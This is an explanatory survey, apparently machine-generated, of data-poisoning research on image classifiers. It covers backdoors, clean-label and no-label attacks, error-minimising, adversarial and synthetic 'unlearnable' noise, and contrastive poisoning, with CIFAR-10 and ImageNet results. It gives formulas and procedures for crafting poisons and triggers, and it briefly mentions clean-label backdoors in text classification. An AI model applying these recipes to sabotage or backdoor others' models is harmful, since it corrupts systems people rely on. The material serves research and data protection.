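# Data poisoning with and without labels: when an attacker needs ground truth, and what survives relabelling

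## What data poisoning is and where labels enter it

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model fails or misbehaves. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead manipulates the inputs to a model that is already trained. According to NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms.

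A saboteur may poison data to ruin or steer someone else's model. A photographer may poison her own pictures to make them useless to any company that scrapes them for training without asking. Their methods overlap so heavily that "attacker" here means anyone who alters data before its release, including the photographer. The "trainer" is whoever then trains a model on that data.

Many of the experiments use the small image collection that Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include airplane, cat, frog and truck. The training set holds 5,000 pictures of each class, and the remaining 10,000 pictures form the test set. The ordinary way to train on such a collection is supervised learning, in which every picture *x* comes with a label *y*. The trainer adjusts the weights of a neural network *f* to reduce a loss,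 a number that grows as the predictions *f*(*x*) depart from the labels. Most attacks on labelled data exploit the fact that any pattern that predicts the label will reduce the loss, even a faint texture unrelated to the object in the picture.

### Three aims

An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy on all clean test data. A model trained on a poisoned CIFAR-10, for example, misclassifies most ordinary photographs, whatever their class. Some papers call this indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave the attack its usual name when it is used to protect data. The paper used "error-minimising noise", a faint pattern computed to leave almost no error for training to correct.

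Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for one chosen input, or a handful, and leaves the rest alone. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to take a particular airplane for a frog. They started from a real frog picture *b* and searched for a poison image *p* that still looks like *b* but that the network represents almost as it represents the airplane *t*:

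$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

Here *f* gives the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final classifying layer, and β sets how closely the poison must resemble the frog. A human labeller sees a frog and labels it as one. When the trainer fits the model to that label, the boundary between the classes may shift enough to put the airplane in the frog class too. In a test on classifying dogs and fish, where the trainer retrained only the last layer of an existing network, a single poison image succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and average test accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. When the trainer retrained every layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the attack needed about 50 poison images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

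A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. NIST credits the first backdoor to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a target class. The trained model then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) formally defines the goals of both the availability attack and the backdoor. For a loss *L*, the availability attacker wants the average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over clean data to be high. The backdoor attacker wants the average of *L*(*f*(*x* ⊕ *T*), *y*<sub>target</sub>) to be low, where *x* ⊕ *T* is an input with the trigger *T* applied. The backdoor attacker also has good reason to preserve accuracy on clean data, because a drop would reveal the attack.

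### Changing labels, reading labels, training on labels

Labels can enter an attack at three points. The attacker may change them, and may also read them to decide which images to alter and how. The trainer may then train on them, on other labels, or on none.

Much of the literature classifies attacks only by what the attacker changes. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), for instance, separates attacks that alter labels, attacks that alter inputs and attacks that alter both, and treats "input modification" and "clean-label" as two names for the same thing. This division is sensible for anyone inspecting a dataset for wrong labels, but it doesn't show how much the attacker had to know.

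In BadNets, a dirty-label attack, the attacker stamps the patch on pictures of cats and trucks and relabels them "airplane". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, objected that such samples are often blatantly mislabelled, so anyone who looks through the data may find them. Their alternative is a clean-label attack, which leaves every label correct. The clean-label setting also fits cases where the attacker has no access to the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside process.

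A clean-label backdoor attack still requires knowledge of the labels, if anything more than a dirty-label one does. In a dirty-label attack, as *NT-ML* (2025) describes it, the attacker collects training images at random, adds the trigger and changes their labels to the target class. A clean-label attacker cannot change labels, and so must first find images that already belong to the target class. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, make the same distinction for text. They note that researchers consider clean-label attacks harder because the content of each sample already fits its label, so a model can classify it correctly without the trigger. Turner and colleagues addressed this by making the target-class images harder to classify before adding the trigger, which pushed the model towards using the trigger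 as the easier cue.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the data and its labels. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor that requires only representative examples of the target class, whereas earlier methods relied on knowledge of the entire training set. Shafahi and colleagues needed a target image and a base image that a labeller would place in the intended class. By contrast, Huang and colleagues used each image's label to compute its noise. Their method is label-guided, but it is also clean-label because it leaves all the labels unchanged.

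*How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced the no-label backdoor. The attacker hosts an unofficial copy of someone else's unlabelled dataset, such as a collection of 500,000 electron-microscope images, and has neither the labels nor the expertise to produce them. The attacker can only pick out images that seem to belong together and add a trigger to them.

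| Type of attack | Changes labels? | Reads labels? | A backdoor on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Yes | Hardly, in the simplest recipe | Stamp random pictures and relabel them "airplane" |
| Clean-label | No | Yes, for at least the class in question | Stamp pictures that already carry the label "airplane" |
| No-label | No | No | Stamp a group of pictures that look alike |

The table leaves out the trainer, because the trainer's choice is independent of the attacker's. A trainer can do without labels for most of the work by using contrastive learning. The method takes a picture and makes two altered views of it, for example by cropping and recolouring. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, *z*<sub>i</sub> and *z*<sub>j</sub>, and training lowers this loss:

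$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The function sim measures similarity, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near views from far ones. The loss falls when the two views of one picture move closer together and when views of other pictures move farther from them. SimCLR and MoCo are well-known versions. Some related methods, such as BYOL, don't push views of different pictures apart.

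The result is a feature extractor, which does not yet assign classes to its inputs. To measure how good its features are, researchers freeze it and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on top of it with labelled data. Labels therefore enter at this last step even when the main training used none, and an accuracy figure for contrastive learning always refers to some set of classes.

Two experiments show that an attacker can use labels to poison data that the trainer uses without labels. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the attacker read the labels and put the trigger only on pictures of a single class. The trainer then used SimCLR, without labels, and the model still learned the backdoor. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied trainers who have a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and whose model guesses the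 missing labels during training. He poisoned only the unlabelled images, but he needed to know the label of one picture to do it. He blended step by step from that picture to the one he wanted the model to get wrong, so that the guessed label spread along the chain.

### Two meanings of "label-agnostic"

The term "label-agnostic" has two meanings in this literature, and papers seldom separate them. In the first, it describes an attack in which the attacker computes the poison without the task's class labels, while an attack that uses them is "label-guided". The second meaning concerns what the poison does afterwards. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023), which proposes protective noise based on groups of similar images, uses the term for a setting in which the trainer may label the data quite differently from the attacker. For example, the owner may label a picture "cat" and the trainer may label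 it "animal".

CIFAR-100, for example, has two labelling schemes, meaning sets of classes with a rule for assigning examples to them. Krizhevsky gives each image one label from 100 fine classes and one from 20 coarse classes, so a photograph labelled "maple" is also labelled "trees". Suppose an attacker adds a different noise pattern to each fine class. If the trainer uses the coarse labels, each pattern still corresponds to exactly one class, and the poison could in principle keep working. If the attacker instead knew only the coarse labels and gave all trees one pattern, a trainer using the fine labels would have five kinds of tree with identical noise, and the model would have to use the rest of the image to tell them apart.

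Both of those attackers use labels, but only one has much chance of succeeding under the other scheme. So an attack can be crafted using labels and still work after some change of labels. Nor does crafting a poison without labels guarantee that it will work under every labelling. *Unlearnable Clusters* cites a 2022 finding by Ren and colleagues that noise crafted without labels, to spoil contrastive learning, failed to protect data from supervised training.

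"Without labels" usually means without the labels of the task at hand. An attacker rarely has access to the trainer's model, so they compute the poison on their own model, called a surrogate, and hope the effect transfers. It often transfers well, but unevenly. Huang and colleagues computed noise for each CIFAR-10 image on a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The noise limited another ResNet-18 to 19.93% accuracy, a DenseNet-121 to 20.25%, and the older VGG-11 to 29.00%.

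The surrogate often brings in knowledge that came from labels elsewhere. By default, *Unlearnable Clusters* uses a network trained on the labels of ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Its other option is CLIP, an image-text model trained to match over 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP's image encoder produces features that cover a very wide range of subjects and aren't tied to one fixed list of classes. An attacker who uses CLIP still relies on a good deal of human description, in the form of those captions.

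Attackers commonly use k-means clustering to group images by their features. The attacker picks a number *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the features, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The attacker can use the resulting groups in place of classes, but they may not match the real classes, and different starting positions for the centres can produce different groups.

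### How to read the results

An availability attack succeeds when the trained model has low accuracy on clean test data. That accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of the same network trained on unaltered data, and with chance, which depends on the number of classes. Random guessing gets 10% right on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Huang and colleagues used the same type of noise on both datasets and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.96% to 14.81% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 model ended with lower accuracy but kept more of what it could have learned, since 14.81% is almost fifteen times chance and 19.93% is about twice chance.

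A successful backdoor keeps clean accuracy high and also has a high attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. When Wang and colleagues used the labels to poison images from one CIFAR-10 class, clean accuracy was 86.56% and the attack success rate was 99.60%. When they put the same trigger on the same number of randomly chosen images, clean accuracy was almost the same at 86.90%, but the success rate was only 14.93%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. An attacker without labels cannot name a target class beforehand, so for these attacks Wang and colleagues treat whichever class receives the most triggered images as the target. This is a more lenient measure than requiring a class chosen in advance.

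Papers also state a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow to any pixel. CIFAR-10 stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to the range from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps up or down. A pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) could become (128, 56, 203), for example, but not (129, 64, 200). Huang and colleagues adopt this limit because earlier work found such changes imperceptible to people. *Unlearnable Clusters* allows 16/255, so its results and theirs are not directly comparable. A visible patch of the BadNets kind has no such limit, since it replaces the pixels underneath.

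The share of the data that the attacker alters differs even more between the fields. Studies of unlearnable examples usually alter all of it. *Unlearnable Clusters* justifies this with the example of a social-media company that protects every picture its users upload, and the assumption is reasonable for such an owner. Some availability attacks have needed less. Carlini mentions an early one that reduced a spam classifier to chance by modifying 1% of a training set. Backdoor studies mostly alter small shares. *Narcissus* reports success with 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 pictures in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

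A small share of a dataset can be a large share of one class. Wang and colleagues poison 6% of their CIFAR-10 training data and 0.6% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet. If the classes are equal in size and all the poison is in one class, both figures amount to 60% of that class. These quantities matter to an outsider who has to get data into somebody else's collection. *SAGE* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale dataset of captioned images, by buying expired domains that the dataset still listed. That would be about 40,000 images, though not necessarily from the class the attacker wants.

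## The case for crafting poison with labels

In supervised training, any pattern that predicts the label lowers the loss, so a model trained to recognise cats may learn an accidental cue instead of what a cat looks like. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions two cases from earlier research. An image model failed to recognise cows once researchers removed the grass around them, and some language models used the word "not" to predict negative labels.

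An attacker who knows the label of every picture can add a pattern that is a simpler and more reliable cue to the label than anything already in the picture. If a faint pattern predicts "cat" perfectly, the model gains little from learning about ears and whiskers. Clean test pictures don't contain the pattern, so the model fails on them. Supporters of label-guided poisoning therefore argue that the attacker should use the labels, because training rewards the model for predicting them.

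Ideally, the attacker would choose noise δ<sub>i</sub> for each training picture so that the finished model does as badly as possible on clean data:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),\,y\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

θ stands for the weights of the network *f*. The left-hand part describes the attacker's aim, and the right-hand part describes the trainer, who fits the weights to the noisy pictures. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) explains that nobody can solve this problem directly for a neural network, because a single improvement to the noise would require working backwards through an entire training run. Practical attacks therefore solve an easier problem.

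### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues replaced the attacker's maximisation with a second minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The weights and the noise are now both optimized to lower the same loss. This leaves almost no error to correct, so little training signal remains for the model to learn from the rest of the picture.

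The attacker starts with a randomly initialised surrogate and trains it on the noisy pictures for a short burst, ten updates in the case of CIFAR-10. The attacker then holds the surrogate fixed and improves the noise on every picture with this step:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'_t),\,y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>*L* shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss. The function Π<sub>ε</sub> then cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget. Huang and colleagues set α to a tenth of the budget and took 20 steps per picture. They alternated between training the surrogate and updating the noise until the surrogate misclassified fewer than 1% of the noisy pictures. The bursts of training have to be short, presumably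 because a surrogate that had already learned the pictures would leave little loss for the noise to remove. Every step depends on the label *y*, since a different label would give a different gradient and therefore a different pattern.

This procedure produces sample-wise noise, with a separate pattern for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Huang and colleagues also made class-wise noise, which has only ten patterns, one for each class. The attacker builds up the cat pattern, for example, by taking one step on each cat picture in turn. A fifth of the training data was enough to compute the class-wise noise, which took about 10% of the time needed to train a model normally, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise.

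Class-wise noise was also the stronger of the two, leaving a ResNet-18 with 16.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It held up better against Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Mixup raised accuracy to 58.51% under sample-wise noise but only to 17.63% under class-wise noise. The drawback, as Yu and colleagues point out, is that a trainer who recovers a shared pattern from one leaked picture can remove it from all the others that carry it.

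Huang and colleagues also tried random noise. The network learned normally when each picture got its own noise, but when all the pictures in a class got the same random pattern, it stopped learning anything useful after about the fifteenth pass through the data. Much of the effect therefore came from sharing a pattern within each class, even if nobody had optimised the pattern. A trainer could still get a good model by stopping early when the patterns were random, but not when they were optimised.

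### Adversarial poisoning

Fowl and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction, by raising the loss. They used adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make an already trained classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker first trains a classifier on clean data and then freezes it. With its fixed weights θ\*, an untargeted attack looks for noise that makes the classifier wrong in any way at all:

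$$\max_{\delta}\sum_i L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

A class-targeted attack chooses the wrong answer in advance:

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_i L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_i)\big)$$

The function *g* pairs each class with a different one. Fowl and colleagues used the class three places down the list, so cat images received noise that the classifier identified as frog, and frog images received noise that it identified as truck. They left the published labels unchanged, so the trainer receives a picture of a cat, labelled "cat", that also contains features a network associates with frogs.

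A model trained on such pictures learns to associate frog features with the label "cat", so it classifies clean frogs as cats. Fowl and colleagues found that their poisoned networks confused exactly the classes that the attack had paired. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned training pictures, but only 6.16% of the same pictures without the noise. The second figure is below chance, so the model had learned systematically wrong associations.

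Huang and colleagues tried error-maximising noise with 20 optimisation steps per picture and reported that it could not stop a network from learning when each picture had its own pattern. Fowl and colleagues later used 250 steps. In their tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 16.53% with 50 steps to 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250, so the earlier attempt probably failed because it used too few steps.

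They also attacked the full ImageNet collection, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. The choice of loss mattered far more here. Untargeted noise left a ResNet-18 with 36.63% accuracy, and class-targeted noise left it with 1.45%. They attribute the gap to the untargeted attack pushing most pictures towards a few wrong classes. If hundreds of classes all receive similar features, those features don't help a model tell the classes apart, and it may not learn to use them. The class-targeted attack gives each class its own set of false features.

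### What happens when the labels match the noise

Fowl and colleagues tested whether the noise destroyed information or merely attached it to the wrong label. They kept the poisoned pictures unchanged but relabelled each one with the class that the attacker's classifier assigned to it after the attack. If the noise made that classifier classify a dog as a cat, the training label became "cat", although a person would still see a dog.

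Correcting the labels raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures from 6.25% to 78.98%, or to 75.69% when the new labels were the classifier's full list of class probabilities. The pictures stayed the same, so the labels alone account for the difference. The noise contained enough information about the classes to train a fairly good model, though not one that matched the 94.56% achieved with clean data.

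The corrected labels came from a network trained on clean CIFAR-10, so the recovery might have come from information carried by the labels, regardless of the pictures. As a control, Fowl and colleagues used the same network to label pictures from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Training on those gave only 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the recovery must have come from features in the poisoned pictures.

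A further test used class-targeted noise with corrected labels and removed every picture of a cat from the training set. The trained network could still recognise clean cats, because pictures of another class carried cat features and the label "cat". It failed to recognise clean frogs, whose features appeared only in the removed cat pictures, and tended to classify them as trucks.

The poison therefore lies in the pairing of features with labels. An attacker needs to know the labels to choose a harmful pairing, and a trainer who knew which features had been paired with which labels could undo it. Fowl and colleagues consider that impractical, since the trainer would need the attacker's classifier and hence the clean data. Class-targeted noise may be easier to reverse than they suggest. If every cat becomes a "frog" and every frog a "truck", correcting the labels amounts to renaming the model's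 outputs, and a trainer could in principle work out the new names from a few clean examples of each class.

### Synthetic noise and linear separability

Yu and colleagues asked why noise that lowers the loss and noise that raises it both ruin a model. They separated the noise of several attacks from the pictures and gave each noise pattern the label of its picture. They tried to classify the patterns with a linear model, which can only multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results. Data are linearly separable if such a model can tell the classes apart without error.

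The linear model reached 49.9% training accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 100% on error-minimising noise and class-targeted adversarial noise, and 91.5% on untargeted adversarial noise. Each picture had its own pattern in the sample-wise noise, but the patterns for each class clustered together, contrary to Huang and colleagues' belief that such noise had no explicit correlation with the labels.

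That result left open whether separability caused the damage or merely accompanied it. Yu and colleagues therefore made separable noise from scratch, without looking at any picture or training any surrogate. For CIFAR-10, their method gives each class a different corner of a 25-dimensional hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube, and scatters random points around that corner, one for each picture in the class. Each of a point's 25 coordinates becomes a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The attacker crops the resulting mosaic to the size of the picture, makes it faint, and adds it to a picture of the matching class. The blocks are necessary because without them, test accuracy stayed high when training included routine random cropping and flipping.

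Yu and colleagues' attacker uses only a picture's size and label. The noise still cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.5%, lower than error-minimising noise did. The table gives the main results from the three original papers, all for a ResNet-18.

| Noise | Source | CIFAR-10 accuracy, clean → poisoned | ImageNet accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | Huang and colleagues | 94.77% → 19.93% | 60.42% → 12.20% (100 classes) |
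| Error-minimising, class-wise | Huang and colleagues | 94.95% → 16.42% | 76.52% → 2.70% (100 classes) |
| Adversarial, untargeted | Fowl and colleagues | 94.56% → 6.25% | 66.56% → 36.63% (1,000 classes) |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | Fowl and colleagues | 94.56% → 7.25% | 66.56% → 1.45% (1,000 classes) |
| Synthetic | Yu and colleagues | 94.7% → 13.5% | 79.7% → 11.0% (100 classes) |

The ImageNet column mixes several set-ups. Huang and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255 on ImageNet, twice the limit Fowl and colleagues used, and included only a fifth of the pictures in their sample-wise test. Yu and colleagues limited the overall size of the noise to an average of roughly 6/255 per colour value, without capping each value separately.

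### A two-class example

Suppose a linear model classifies pictures as cats or dogs using two numbers per picture, one for shape and one for texture. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the picture as a cat if the total is positive. In the original pictures, shape predicts the label well but imperfectly, and texture doesn't help predict it. The attacker reads the labels, adds 2 to the texture number of every cat, and subtracts 2 from that of every dog.

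| Pictures | Label | Original (shape, texture) | Poisoned (shape, texture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | cat | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| One | cat | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| One | cat | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Two | dog | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) |
| One | dog | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| One | dog | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

On the original pictures, no rule can get more than six of the eight right, because some cats and dogs have identical numbers. Answering "cat" whenever shape is positive gets six right. On the poisoned pictures, that rule still gets six, but answering "cat" whenever texture is positive gets all eight.

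*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a paper on models that rely on shortcuts, uses a known result about linear models to work out which rule training will find. If the model can separate its training data perfectly, ordinary training with the standard logistic loss moves towards the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. If the weights *w*<sub>shape</sub> and *w*<sub>texture</sub> have a combined length of 1, the poisoned pictures nearest the boundary are *w*<sub>texture</sub> − |*w*<sub>shape</sub>| away from it. That distance is greatest when *w*<sub>shape</sub> is 0 and *w*<sub>texture</sub> is 1, so the trained model ignores shape. It classifies all eight training pictures correctly but only four of the eight originals, which is no better than chance.

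The failure depends on shape being an imperfect predictor of the label. If we remove the one cat and the one dog with misleading shapes, the widest gap comes from giving shape and texture equal weight. The model then gets four of the remaining six originals right and is exactly undecided about the other two. *Peel, Don't Whack* proves more generally that a genuine feature that predicts the label perfectly keeps some weight even beside a perfect shortcut.

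Real noise is too faint to see, unlike a change of 2 to natural values of 1, but it can still have a large effect because a linear model adds up many small changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If every weight has size 1 and the noise moves each value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by about 96, compared with 1 for changing a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum.

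### Recent tests of the shortcut explanation

Work from 2026 supports part of Yu and colleagues' account and contradicts another part. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, computed noise using only a linear classifier as the surrogate. They optimised each pattern so that the classifier could predict the label from the pattern alone but would be unsure when given the altered picture. The noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This is good evidence that a signal simple enough for a linear model to learn can sharply reduce a deep network's accuracy.

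Liu and colleagues also explain the damage differently. They found that networks trained on their data behaved more like linear models, and that older attacks had the same effect although they were not designed to. They suggest that this loss of complexity may make a network less able to learn meaningful features.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that linear shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. Linear classifiers they trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 still classified over 30% of clean pictures correctly, while deep networks fell as low as 10%. If the damage came only from a linear cue, it is hard to see why linear models, which are best suited to such cues, should suffer least. The second version of the cats-and-dogs example shows how a linear model can keep some genuine features, but not why a deep network keeps fewer.

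They also point to effective noise that isn't linearly separable. Autoregressive noise is even less separable than clean CIFAR-10 pictures, yet it cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.41%. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for making data unlearnable, lists it among the methods that need no gradients. Zhu and colleagues report poor separability for adversarial noise too, which conflicts with the 91.5% and 100% that Yu and colleagues measured.

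Zhu and colleagues explain the attacks using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They compared the features a network computes from clean and poisoned pictures. Effective attacks reduced the mutual information between the two sets of features more than random noise did, and larger reductions tended to go with larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). But the match is loose, since autoregressive noise reduced mutual information more than adversarial noise did, yet left the model more accurate. The correlation also covers only about ten kinds of noise, one of which the researchers had designed to reduce mutual information.

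Separable noise is therefore enough to ruin a model, but it probably isn't what all successful attacks have in common. Labels are still just as useful to the attacker. Liu and colleagues train their linear classifier on them, and Zhu and colleagues' attack uses them to draw together the features of pictures in the same class and push different classes apart. That attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%.

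Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, argue, more basically, that raising and lowering the training loss are both heuristics that guarantee nothing. They instead raise the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. They estimate it by checking, for each picture, how mixed the labels of similar pictures are, and then alter the pictures to increase the mixing. They prove that the method won't lower the estimated Bayes error, which is a weaker guarantee than low accuracy on clean data. This method, too, is label-guided, since the attacker needs the labels to measure how mixed they are.

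Separability also makes it harder to protect data without being noticed. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found that a user can tell whether somebody has altered a dataset by checking how easily a simple linear model separates it.

### Advantages, and the assumption of shared labels

Supporters first claim that poison crafted with labels is strong, and its effects carry over to networks that the attacker never used. Fowl and colleagues' untargeted noise left five architectures with between 6.11% and 10.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The main defence they found to work was adversarial training, which restored accuracy to 83.01%. In this method, the trainer keeps adding fresh loss-raising noise to the pictures so that the model learns to resist small changes. It takes a lot of computation, and on ImageNet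 it can lower a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91% even on unpoisoned data.

Poisons have become much faster to compute. On a single graphics processor, Yu and colleagues needed roughly an hour to compute error-minimising or adversarial noise for CIFAR-10, and more than seven hours for their ImageNet subset. Their synthetic noise took under three seconds for either dataset. Adversarial poisoning is more practical for a social-media company with a trained classifier, because it can process each picture as it arrives, whereas Huang and colleagues' method needs the whole training set at once.

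Labels also let the attacker choose which class to damage. When Yu and colleagues added synthetic noise to one CIFAR-10 class, a ResNet-18 recognised 2.7% of clean pictures from that class and 94.7% of the rest. The same method can protect individual people if each person is treated as a class. Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset, and a recognition model identified those 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the figure for protected people to 8%. Labels can similarly help an attacker create a backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that class-wise adversarial noise worked as a trigger, with a success rate above 75% after they had poisoned a fifth of the training data.

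All these results depend on the trainer using the attacker's labels. The same *y* appears in the formula for the noise and in the trainer's loss, and the noise works because the two match. It is reasonable to assume they will match when the owner publishes a labelled dataset, or when the classes are people's identities. The assumption is much less safe for unlabelled photographs on the web, because a trainer may choose other classes or use contrastive learning, and noise built around the original labels can then fail. A further question is whether the attacker's labels need to be true or only consistent within groups of similar pictures.

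Huang and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem when they applied class-wise noise computed on ImageNet to CIFAR-10. They matched the classes by eye, using noise from Siamese cats for cats, from zebras for horses and from oxen for deer. The noise still reduced three networks to around 10% accuracy, but unlike noise computed on CIFAR-10 itself, it let them learn some useful features during the first pass through the data. Huang and colleagues suspected that noise made for narrow classes is somewhat less effective on broader ones.

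## The case for crafting poison without labels

Label-guided poison is designed for a trainer who keeps the owner's labels, but an owner who publishes photographs can't count on that. *Unlearnable Clusters* gives the example of Clearview AI, which scraped billions of personal pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other sites for a commercial face-recognition system.

Labels are worth training on only if pictures with the same label share something visible. If a trainer labelled pictures by whether their file numbers were odd or even, for example, no model could learn the rule from the pictures. Supporters of label-free poisoning therefore try to stop a model from representing what pictures have in common. If they succeed, the model should fail whatever the classes turn out to be.

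The argument is strongest against trainers who learn features first and classes later. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, describe such a trainer's work in two steps:

$$f_p=\arg\min_f L_{\mathrm{CL}}(f;\,D_p) \qquad\text{then}\qquad g_p=\arg\min_g L_{\mathrm{CE}}(g\circ f_p;\,D_e)$$

The trainer first fits the feature extractor *f* to the poisoned pictures *D*<sub>p</sub> with a contrastive loss *L*<sub>CL</sub>, then fits a linear probe *g* to a labelled dataset *D*<sub>e</sub> with a classification loss *L*<sub>CE</sub>. The probe receives only the features, so no choice of labels can recover what the poisoned extractor *f*<sub>p</sub> fails to represent. This argument is weaker when the trainer uses labels from the start, because training then keeps adjusting *f* to fit them.

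### Contrastive Poisoning

Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise lowers a loss that contains the label *y*. He and colleagues kept the double minimisation but used a contrastive loss, which has no *y* in it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\; L_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\,\{x_i+\delta_i\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)$$

The loss covers a batch of *B* pictures because contrastive learning compares pictures with one another. The attacker chooses a contrastive method, such as SimCLR, and alternates between the two minimisations. For sample-wise noise, the attacker trains the encoder on 100 batches with the noise fixed, then improves the noise on another 100 batches with the encoder fixed, and repeats this cycle 600 times. The noise steps use signed gradients, as in Huang and colleagues' method, with the same limit of 8/255.

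A small example shows how noise can lower the loss. A batch of two pictures gives four views. With τ set to 0.5, the value He and colleagues used for SimCLR, the loss for each view is log 3, or about 1.10, if the encoder finds all four views equally similar. The attacker then adds a different texture to each picture, and both textures survive cropping and recolouring. An encoder that detects only the textures could give two views of the same picture a similarity of 1 and views of different pictures a similarity of 0. The loss would fall to 0.24, although the encoder had learned nothing about what either picture shows.

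The textures have to survive the heavy alterations that contrastive learning makes to its pictures. A random crop and a colour change may ruin noise computed for the whole, unaltered picture. He et al. therefore calculate the gradient through the alterations. If one of them multiplies brightness by *r*, for example, raising an input pixel by a small amount raises the output pixel by *r* times as much, so the gradient for the noise gains a factor of *r*. A crop passes the gradient to the pixels inside it and gives zero for those outside. Over many random crops, every part of the noise gets adjusted, so the pattern can work wherever the crop falls.

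MoCo and BYOL need a further change. These methods pass one view through the ordinary encoder and the other through a momentum encoder, a slowly changing copy whose weights ξ follow the ordinary encoder's weights θ:

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

He et al. set *m* to 0.99 for MoCo and 0.999 for BYOL, so each update moves the copy only a small fraction of the way towards the main encoder. During ordinary training, the gradient doesn't flow through the copy, because the averaging rule determines its weights. But the attacker's noise is in both views and affects the output of both encoders, so the attacker adds the gradients from both branches. In tests with sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, MoCo reached 74.8% accuracy and BYOL 79.9% when the attacker used the gradient from one branch. Using both reduced accuracy to 55.1% and 59.6%, respectively.

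### Results when the attacker guesses the method

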